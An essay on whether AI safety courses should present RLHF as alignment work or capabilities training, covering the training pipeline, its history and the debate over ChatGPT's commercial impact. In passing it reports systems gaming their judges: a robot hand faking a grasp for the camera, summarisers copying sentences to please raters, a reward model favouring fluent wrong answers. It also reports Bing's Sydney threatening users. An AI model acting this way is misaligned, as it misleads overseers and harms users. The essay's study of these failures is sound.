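# Should AI safety courses teach RLHF as alignment work or as capabilities training?

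## What RLHF is and what a syllabus decides about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would choose, and the first system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and the developers of most large chatbots have since used some form of it.

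AI safety courses disagree about how to present RLHF. Some teach it as the main technique in use for getting models to do what people want. Others teach it as a way of making AI products more useful, with safety as a secondary effect at best. Still others teach it as a partial method whose failures motivate the rest of the course. The ambiguity comes from the research itself. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues observed that RLHF is both a basic technique for studying alignment and a practical method for systems already on the market. They called for a critical look at the relation between "RLHF as an alignment strategy and RLHF as an engineering tool".

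### The pipeline, step by step

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates text by picking a likely token, adding it to the end and repeating.

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make it better at predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gave Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with executive orders, a treaty on plant varieties and facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates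 of his two terms, then stopped.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model on these with the same next-token method as before. For InstructGPT, whose recipe most courses still teach, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The model learns the question-and-answer format and some basic skills.

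Next, the developers have the model write two or more answers to one prompt, and a person marks which is better. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of the course that accompanies the textbook, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; the other mentions light, "the atmosphere and stuff" and physics in general. The person picks the answer about wavelengths. The main attraction of the method is that judging an explanation is easier than defining or writing a good one. The method also depends on the quality of the judges. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that their own choices matched those of their paid crowdworkers only about 63% of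 the time.

From the comparisons the developers fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output altered, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. To connect numbers with choices, they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

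$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the rewards counts, as Lambert points out: add 100 to both and the probability stays the same. Training then consists of lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the actual choice. For one comparison the loss is

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

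where the logarithm is the natural one. The loss is near zero when the reward model gave the chosen answer a much higher score and grows without limit as it errs in the other direction.

The formula is convenient because it treats a preference as the difference between two positions on a single scale, but the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways that people's preferences don't fit this model. They change during labeling, depend on context and wording, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions, which the method reduces to one number.

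The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ordinarily the reward comes from the environment. For example, a thermostat gets reward when the room is at the right temperature. In RLHF the reward comes from the reward model instead. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels at this stage.

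Left alone, the process goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want and the language model will drift towards whatever it happens to overrate. Lambert describes the symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in an extremely wrong answer. So developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The model in training, $\pi$, is adjusted to maximise

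$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ the starting model, and the first term is the average reward. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from the starting one. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. An answer the new model gives ten times as often as the old one counts as about 2.3 in that average. $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized, which varies a good deal in practice. Bai and colleagues set their version of $\beta$ to 0.001 with a divergence typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a reward point, and they suspected they could have done without it.

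### One pair of scores

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The predicted probability that a person prefers A depends on the difference between the scores, and here it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31, which produces a stronger correction. If the scores were 4.0 and 1.0, the loss for a choice of A would be only 0.05, so training on many such choices pushes the scores apart.

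Developers can check the 0.73 prediction. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, meaning that among pairs with a given gap in score, people chose the higher-scored answer about as often as the formula predicted. Calibration got worse at high scores, the range that reinforcement learning pushes answers toward.

Lambert derives the exact solution to the last stage's penalised objective. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If A and B, with the same two scores, were the only answers and the starting model was equally likely to write either, the trained model would write A 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$.

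For example, one prompt might ask for help planning a bank robbery, with a polite refusal as A and a plan as B. Another might ask for a summary of a long article, with A covering the main points and B missing them. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0 in both cases, the predicted preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31 each time, and the reinforcement learning that follows runs on the same code. Most people would call the refusal a safety behaviour and the better summary a skill, but neither formula has a term for that difference.

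Bai and colleagues did almost exactly this. They collected two sets of comparisons, 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness in the core data, and fitted reward models to each set and to mixtures. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two replies. The researchers rewarded the other reply, so even which reply counted as "better" depended on how they interpreted the labels. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, which means the same procedure had produced reward models that often preferred opposite replies. The researchers also mixed in comparisons of summaries, which they called a specialised skill, and accuracy did not fall on either kind of comparison.

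Classifying RLHF work by its data instead of its formula settles the extreme cases, with refusals counted as alignment and summaries as capabilities. It doesn't settle the helpfulness comparisons, in which people asked for help with whatever they liked and chose the reply that served them better. How to classify those depends on what one means by "alignment" and "capabilities".

### Alignment, capabilities and post-training

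From here on, alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. Capabilities are what a system can do, whatever it is trying to do. A model that can write secure code but plants a flaw in it against its user's wishes is capable and misaligned. If a model tries to get a sum right and fails, it may still be perfectly aligned.

Whether RLHF counts as alignment or capabilities work depends on where an author draws the line between them. Ouyang and colleagues called a model aligned when it acts as the user intends, which includes following explicit instructions, staying truthful and avoiding harm. By that definition, writing a better summary for a user who asked for one is an improvement in alignment. They claimed only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to any broader "human values". Dung and Mai (2025),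 in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define alignment research as developing techniques to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm, especially catastrophic harm. They argue that RLHF can make a model safer because raters who consistently reward harmless behaviour shift it towards safer outputs, and add that RLHF for helpfulness also makes a freshly pretrained model more usable. Their definition would count teaching a model to refuse harmful requests as alignment, but would class the better summary as a gain in usability.

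"Capabilities" is ambiguous too. Some authors include usefulness to customers, so anything that makes a chatbot more pleasant to work with counts. Others use the word only for underlying ability, and then it matters where the ability came from. Dung and Mai write that in the standard pipeline, a model learns most of its capabilities in pretraining and alignment training only draws them out. Lambert calls a similar idea the elicitation view, and compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, from which a team can get much more speed over a season without replacing it. But he applies the view only to lighter training recipes and thinks it fits the most compute-intensive models poorly. Suppose a base model has learned who was president in 2006 but can't be relied on to give the answer and stop. Training it to do so makes it more useful to customers, which is a new capability in the broad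 sense, but perhaps adds no underlying ability.

The term "post-training" avoids this difficulty because it refers only to timing. It covers all training after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and everything developers have added since. Post-training has grown a lot since InstructGPT, whose recipe had three steps and used tens of thousands of prompts. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 with its full recipe, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training. A unit that covers only the InstructGPT pipeline therefore teaches the core of the method as it was in 2022.

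Units on RLHF also cover three closely related methods, often under the same name. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human judges with a language model that rates answers against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum as RLHF but trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a fast-growing share of post-training, rewards the model when a program can verify its result, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests.

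### Where a syllabus shows its framing

A lecturer can therefore teach RLHF's five stages and two formulas more or less as they stand. The choice is in the surrounding material, and it shows in the unit title, the learning objective, the core readings and the exercise.

Unit titles are the quickest part of a syllabus to compare. Lambert's own course has units called "Reward Models", "Over-optimization" and "Product & Character", while Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* unit is named after the engineering process. An AI safety course could put the same slides under "Alignment techniques" or "Why current methods fall short". But a lecturer can easily change a title, and it may only reflect the order of the timetable.

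The learning objective is what students should be able to do afterwards. A lecturer who asks students to "explain how human feedback brings a model closer to its users' intentions" treats RLHF as alignment work, while one who asks them to "train a reward model and raise a chatbot's win rate against a baseline" treats it as product engineering. A third lecturer might ask students to name a failure that better feedback would not fix. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between problems that improved RLHF could address and those that require another method.

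The opening pages of a reading largely shape how students see RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues begin by claiming that large models are not aligned with their users, and propose human feedback as one way to change that. Lambert's introduction focuses on style, format and warmth, and describes safety as an early and popular application. Casper and colleagues spend most of their paper on what goes wrong with RLHF. Sometimes the choice of pages within one work matters as much. A student who reads Bai and colleagues for the attempts to provoke harmful replies may come away with a different idea of the paper's purpose than one who reads the experiments on programming skill.

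The exercise is the most informative of the four, because it determines what students practise and what counts as success. Any course can start from the pair of scores above. One class might then train a reward model on harmful requests and measure how often the resulting chatbot refuses, while another uses the same notebook on summaries and measures how often readers prefer the output. A class on failures could try to fool the reward model. Bai and colleagues give an example, written by hand, in which someone asks how American presidential elections work. Their reward model strongly preferred a fluent, detailed reply that got the number of electors wrong over one that admitted not knowing and suggested a search.

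These four markers can conflict within a single unit. A week with "alignment" in its title may include an assignment that measures only how often users like the answer. In that case, the assignment is a better guide than the title to what students learned to do.

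## The case for teaching RLHF as alignment work

The researchers who got RLHF working on modern neural networks did so because they worried about misaligned AI. A lecturer who teaches RLHF as alignment work can point to that origin, the later alignment research that depends on RLHF, and how today's chatbots behave.

### From an overseer's ratings to language models

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, dates his first post on the topic to 2015, when most writing on AI safety concerned machines that pursue goals of their own. His early post *Approval directed agents* describes an alternative, in which an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. RLHF has the same structure, with a reward model supplying the estimate.

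The obstacle was the cost of Hugh's time. In *Efficient feedback*, another early post, Christiano considered a question-answering system. If the system learns by copying answers people write, it gets no credit for a good answer that differs from theirs. It also never learns to outperform them, or to admit that it doesn't know something any person would know. If people score the system's own answers instead, they have to keep scoring, because the answers change as the system learns. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the scores. He also saw an advantage in having people compare answers, because comparisons stay usable as the answers improve, while absolute scores need constant adjustment. He thought efficient feedback mattered for "AI control", his term at the time for roughly what this field now calls alignment, because training with more human involvement was generally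 safer and the expense was already preventing researchers from trying such methods.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, took up a related proposal by Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project on human oversight, which started from the problem that close human control becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable.

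Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that going straight to real people would be more compelling. The result was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. Its opening example is a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a good reward function for such tasks, and a simple one tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The paper links this difficulty to concerns about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems.

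Their method was the pipeline from the previous section without the language model. A person watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. In OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers added that they had spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand and got a less elegant flip.

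OpenAI did the work with DeepMind's safety team and presented it as typical of its own safety team's research. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made learned rewards the basis of a research agenda. It defined the alignment problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and the first half of its proposed solution was to learn a reward function from the user's feedback.

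Christiano had wanted to move to language models almost at once. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and he later judged his timetable about two and a half times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, saw RLHF as a starting point for debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. The team he built trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called reward learning for language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". The training used 5,000 comparisons, in each of which a person picked the best of four continuations. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was a positive tone and 86%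 when it was vivid physical description.

Safety remained a motive as the results became more useful. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) presented methods motivated partly by longer-term concerns about AI systems that are misaligned with what people want. Some members of the team then began putting the results into production. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which produced InstructGPT.

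### Christiano's reasons

In 2023 Christiano explained why he still stood behind his work on RLHF. He thinks the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people rate an AI's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the AI to take highly rated actions. He never thought this would be enough, because people judge consequences badly and an AI might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He considers it an open question whether these problems become fatal before or after AI has transformed society. But many proposed remedies still involve learning from expensive human evaluations, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical. He wanted to show them it could be done so that they would work on the harder problems.

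His first argument is that fields usually make progress by solving real problems one at a time. A researcher might propose a clever scheme because RLHF would fail to stop an AI from deceiving its overseers. Most audiences will not be persuaded if nobody has built RLHF or observed the deception, especially if current models have plenty of everyday faults that a basic method could fix.

He also argues that building a system tests claims about its failures better than reasoning about them in advance. The early projects support him. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. They fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image, which helped the evaluators judge depth. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisers had become "smart copiers", which lifted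 whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. The paid raters preferred these summaries to ones people had written, though not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Both are small examples of a system optimising for a judge's blind spot, and researchers found both by running the method. They don't show how a much more capable system would behave, which is the subject of most of the arguments that Christiano thinks the safety community takes too seriously.

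RLHF also shares components with other alignment proposals. Debate needs a model of what a human judge will find convincing. Recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants trained with earlier reward models to help them evaluate a more capable system, needs a reward model at every step. Both therefore rest on learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from the same line of work at OpenAI, is a working example. People can't easily judge the summary of a book they haven't read, so the researchers split the task into smaller ones that people could judge and trained on that feedback. They expected human feedback on hard tasks to be a critical part of the alignment problem. Their decomposition was fixed in advance and suited only summarising, although they thought the general techniques could apply to any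 task.

Christiano himself raised a strong objection to this argument. He had expected debate and decomposition to start working well on models about the size of Curie, a smaller member of the GPT-3 family, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work didn't do well on GPT-3 either. Safety researchers could have spent those years on approaches that suited small models and left RLHF for others to build later. This weakens the case for having done the research early. It is a weaker objection to teaching RLHF now, because a student who wants to understand debate still needs to know how a reward model works and where it fails.

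Christiano's last argument is that alignment researchers need engineering experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky believes this because he hasn't tried to make such things work, and that some of the plans he rejects are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. If alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful, they would have little practice by the time they had a better method to implement. How much this matters depends on how similar that method is to RLHF. Christiano expects the skills to transfer even to very different methods, but he offers no data to support this.

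Other safety researchers have given overlapping reasons on the field's forums. One writes that human feedback is better than fully automated rewards, such as winning games or predicting the next token, so it was worth moving the culture at AI companies towards it. The same writer adds that debate, recursive reward modelling and training for interpretability all depend on human feedback already working fairly well, and that a new alignment scheme needs a realistic baseline to beat. The writer also accepts that a powerful AI trained on human feedback alone would probably end up taking over, attributes the same view to Christiano, and advises safety researchers against spending much more time refining plain RLHF, for instance by reducing the number of comparisons it needs. Another commenter recalls that a decade earlier people in the field despaired of ever writing human values into a reward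 function, and counts it as progress that companies now expect to use something like RLHF by default.

### Why assistants behave, and why companies adopted RLHF

Most students in a safety course will have used a chatbot that refuses to help plan a bank robbery. A base model doesn't reliably refuse such requests, so a course that omits RLHF leaves out much of the reason chatbots mostly behave well. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI take it as established in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that reinforcement learning on human preferences improves both the capabilities and the safety of models.

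They also describe the method's weaknesses. Raters without precise instructions can produce data that makes a model too cautious, or judgmental when it refuses, and developers may have to relabel data whenever they change the policy. The researchers replaced much of the human feedback on safety with a language model that checks answers against detailed rules, and used the result directly as reward. On a score out of 100 that measures how well a model balances safety and usefulness, their method reached 97.1 and a human-feedback baseline 91.7. This is the comparison with a baseline that the forum answer referred to. A class that attributes every polite refusal to human raters will misdescribe models trained in this newer way.

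Christiano's own view also weakens the argument from good behaviour. He thinks people overestimate the difference RLHF makes to a model compared with the techniques developers would otherwise have used, and that cruder methods could fix most of the same problems. If he is right, supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would account for much of the good behaviour students see. A course can still truthfully say that RLHF helps explain why assistants behave well. To claim that RLHF is the explanation, a lecturer would need to show the class a base model, a fine-tuned model and an RLHF model side by side.

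Another argument starts from the fact that companies adopted RLHF. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post from the company AE Studio, argues that alignment can make a system more capable, contrary to the common assumption that safety makes systems less useful (the "alignment tax"). RLHF is its main example. Companies use the method because they couldn't compete without it, probably not out of concern about catastrophe, and their models became less toxic as a result. The post compares GPT-4 with its base model and finds the finished product far more useful and far more aligned. It also cites the finding by Bai and colleagues that alignment training improved their large models, while models below about 10 billion parameters lost some capability.

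For a teacher, this makes RLHF a case study in how a safety method gets into products. Competition pushes companies to adopt a technique that improves their products, but they adopt one that makes their products worse only out of goodwill or because the law requires it. AE Studio also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to advancing capabilities than those colleagues turned out to be. The survey shows what these researchers think is acceptable, not whether RLHF makes advanced AI safer.

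Readers of *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected to its use of "tax". One pointed out that developers usually have raters reward good manners and good help in the same judgement. If raters were told to reward only helpfulness, he thought, the model would probably lose nothing and might gain, since users complain about refusals. In his view, harmlessness training still makes a model less useful, but the helpfulness training that comes with it hides the loss. Another reader said that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing when the comparison is with a base model that ignores instructions. His example of a real tax was a base model that sometimes wrote professional code with a deliberate hidden backdoor, compared with an RLHF model that reliably wrote novice-level code with none.

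A third reader separated three quantities that people call the alignment tax: how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one, how much harder a typical transformative AI is to build if it has to be safe, and how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI in general. The last can be negative while the other two are positive. In reply, the writers agreed that usefulness gained through alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, but said RLHF differs from ordinary dual-use research because improving both alignment and capabilities is part of how it works. The post had already described RLHF as far from perfect and said it probably won't scale.

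AE Studio has since made the same pitch to policymakers and investors in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, which compares alignment research to the F-16, a fighter whose advocates were at first dismissed as naive by military leaders. The company has an interest in the conclusion, though the argument doesn't depend on that. A more serious problem is that companies would also adopt RLHF if it were simply a good way to improve products. Their use of it is evidence that it's useful, but whether it also reduces the risks that concern a safety course needs separate evidence.

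### What Christiano's limit means for a lesson

Christiano tentatively favours improving RLHF, but he rejects the loose association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He thinks a project should come with an argument that it helps with some important failure, and he doesn't claim that studying or improving RLHF necessarily does more good than harm. He answers the charges that RLHF hides problems and that it hastened investment in AI, but neither answer exempts a project from needing such an argument.

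He names several kinds of work that would pass. One is robustness to rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million requests and its developers train on ten thousand, they have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, so more feedback of the same sort will hardly help. Another is getting correct answers in areas where human judges can't tell which answer is correct. He would also welcome work on clear cases in which a model apparently has information it doesn't give its users, and on small laboratory versions of the failures feared in far more capable systems.

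A lecturer can apply the same test to a lesson plan. An objective such as "train a reward model and raise the win rate" fails because it doesn't specify a failure to correct. The lecturer can fix this without changing much of the code. In the summarising exercise from the previous section, for example, the lecturer can tell students about the smart copiers. Students then train a reward model on quick judgements, check whether it overrates copied sentences, and have slower, better-informed judges compare the summaries again. They hand in an account of the failure, how they changed the feedback, and whether the copying declined. Students whose summaries became more popular while the copying stayed the same should be able to explain that they improved a product without correcting the failure.

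The limit also affects the readings. The 2017 paper works well in a first session because its first page gives an example of the failure, a robot whose reward function nobody can write. The robot hand belongs in the same session because the remedy produces a new failure there. For the summarising work, the lecturer would have to add the missing argument, perhaps by asking who checks a summary when no rater has time to read the original. Students can then read the book-summarising project as a partial answer.

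### Does the origin of a method classify it?

The historical argument also has weaknesses, because alignment researchers did not invent learning from human preferences. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as one published by Akrour and others in 2012. Their contribution was to scale it up to deep reinforcement learning. Slides from Stanford's CS329X begin the history in 2008 with TAMER, a system for training an agent through a person's evaluations, before they come to the 2017 paper. The RLHF Book's lecture on preferences traces another lineage through philosophy, economics and optimal control, each with its own idea of what a preference is. A lecturer can truthfully put safety researchers at the centre of the story when the subject is the project that brought the idea into language models, but in a history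 of the idea itself they are one group among many that borrowed it.

There is still good evidence that the motive was safety. The Future of Life Institute's grant shows that Christiano was working on the burden of human oversight as a safety problem in 2016, well before companies were selling chatbots trained with RLHF. The grant matters because the papers' introductions and OpenAI's 2017 announcement, which ended by inviting readers to join its safety team, might have overstated the safety motive.

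Even so, a motive in 2016 doesn't settle what a training run is for in 2026. A company that uses the same algorithm to make its assistant more charming doesn't share the original purpose. Alignment researchers' own judgements of the work have also changed. In 2017 its most important result was cutting the amount of human feedback needed by about three orders of magnitude, because cost stood in the way of safer training. The forum answer that defended RLHF a few years later listed further savings of that kind as something safety researchers should mostly leave alone. By then the technique was practical, so making it cheaper no longer removed an obstacle to alignment. The technical task was much the same both times, so a student would have to know which problem was holding safety research back at the time to classify it.

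## The case for teaching RLHF as capabilities training

The case for teaching RLHF as capabilities training is based on the method's effects, whatever the motives behind it. On this view, RLHF turned language models into products that companies could sell. Sales attract investment, and investment produces more capable models sooner, which is dangerous if nobody yet knows how to control them. If a course presents RLHF as alignment work, some students will take jobs improving it, believing they are reducing risk. A lecturer who accepts this argument should either tell the class that RLHF mostly serves capabilities or leave it to machine learning courses, some of which already teach it as ordinary post-training.

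One reader of AE Studio's post on the negative alignment tax pointed out that a website could use RLHF to train an AI moderator that removes spambots, with people rating its decisions, but a spammer could also use it to train the bots, with people rating how human the text looks and how much it makes them want to buy. The reader thought the spammer had the easier job, and that the usual arguments for RLHF show only that it makes AI more valuable economically, as any advance in capabilities does. AE Studio replied that without such techniques models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. The reader considered that sort of misuse a normal downside of a new technology. This undervalues refusals, which are a real safety behaviour, but for most commercial models a company with a product to sell does decide what the ratings reward.

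### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

The most detailed argument about RLHF's commercial effect took place in early 2023 in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well.

About two months after ChatGPT's release, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate happens, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, in addition to GPT-3's effect. He credited RLHF with most of that. He also doubted that others would have done the same thing at the same time, because no other lab focused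 on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half he counted between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

Habryka had been making this argument for two years. When he told people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, they answered that if it did, researchers who cared about products would already be working on it. He remembered Christiano giving the same answer, but said he might have the details wrong.

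Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were mainly for developers, and had made it much easier to try. The public also hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, so the release went viral. He thought a chatbot trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that the public would have caught up anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He accepted that one could reasonably call the release a very destructive decision by OpenAI, but not that it had brought in $10 billion that would otherwise never have arrived.

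Habryka then guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that about half of this could plausibly vary from year to year and that products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. His $10 billion is 8–20% of that. This share seemed about right to him, since ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years.

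Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. Adding $10 billion to $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which he was probably happy to accept. He also defended Habryka's arithmetic against his own earlier complaint that effects this large would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. For independent causes, the variances add up rather than the effects. If annual investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred such causes could each move it by $10 billion, because $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$.

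Another commenter thought the total was inflated. If four big companies each spent $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person, but the companies' whole staffs came to only 100,000–200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies spent about $50 billion together. Habryka's $10 billion would then be a fifth of their spending, which is a much bigger shock and also harder to believe.

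The harm to safety depends on how much sooner dangerous systems arrive. Christiano estimated that a lasting 2–5% increase in investment would bring forward AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) by one or two weeks, and that a one-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week. Taking everything into account, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka put the delay at 8–16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful per dollar, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to three to ten. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between companies, and from his expectation that the extra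 money would draw in more.

Both men acknowledged that their numbers rest on no data beyond a few public facts. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. He worried less about the weeks than about the number of companies in the race, because Microsoft and Google struck him as less careful than the existing AGI labs and he expected regulation to be harder once both were committed. Other commenters replied that large companies often lobby for rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a run of startling products might make the public want regulation.

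Habryka estimated that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. The closest thing to a test was a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used reinforcement learning against a reward model to train only 003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested real but modest gains. One commenter had run small Turing tests on 002, found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on its first day. Another found ChatGPT about as good as 003 and more annoying.

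The comparison is weak evidence for either man's argument. OpenAI had made 002 by asking people to rate a model's outputs and then fine-tuning on the highest-rated ones, so both models had learned from human ratings. The difference between them shows roughly what the reinforcement learning stage adds, which may be much less than what human feedback adds overall. Even that estimate is uncertain, because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data.

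### Sydney

Comparisons of this kind also mostly measure good answers. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly and does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely based on its bad answers. An example came soon after, in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot code-named Sydney to its search engine Bing. In long conversations, it argued with users, insulted them and made threats.

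Habryka took this as new evidence. If Microsoft had spent a few months training Sydney with the next best technique after RLHF and ended up with a product he called "economically unviable", then RLHF had mattered a great deal to ChatGPT's success. The premise was a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, which Simon Willison summarised at the time in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI before OpenAI did its RLHF, and had rushed to ship it to get ahead of Google. He suspected that OpenAI didn't want to share its years of user feedback.

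Later evidence supports part of the guess. Sydney was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining in August 2022 and then spent about six months improving, partly with human feedback, before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Press reports said that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Jacob Roach of Digital Trends judged that the reported warnings "held water" because Microsoft limited the length of conversations shortly after Sydney's launch.

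Whether Microsoft used any RLHF before the launch is less certain. When Microsoft's head of responsible AI engineering described the training in a public presentation, Branwen thought it all sounded like supervised learning. On 1 March Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, announced an update that included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which suggests that some versions had not been trained with RLHF. But a later magazine article, based largely on Microsoft's account, mentioned RLHF by name. Branwen thinks the article is wrong, because Sydney didn't behave like a model trained that way. His inference is reasonable, but it assumes how RLHF affects behaviour, so it can't also be independent evidence of that effect.

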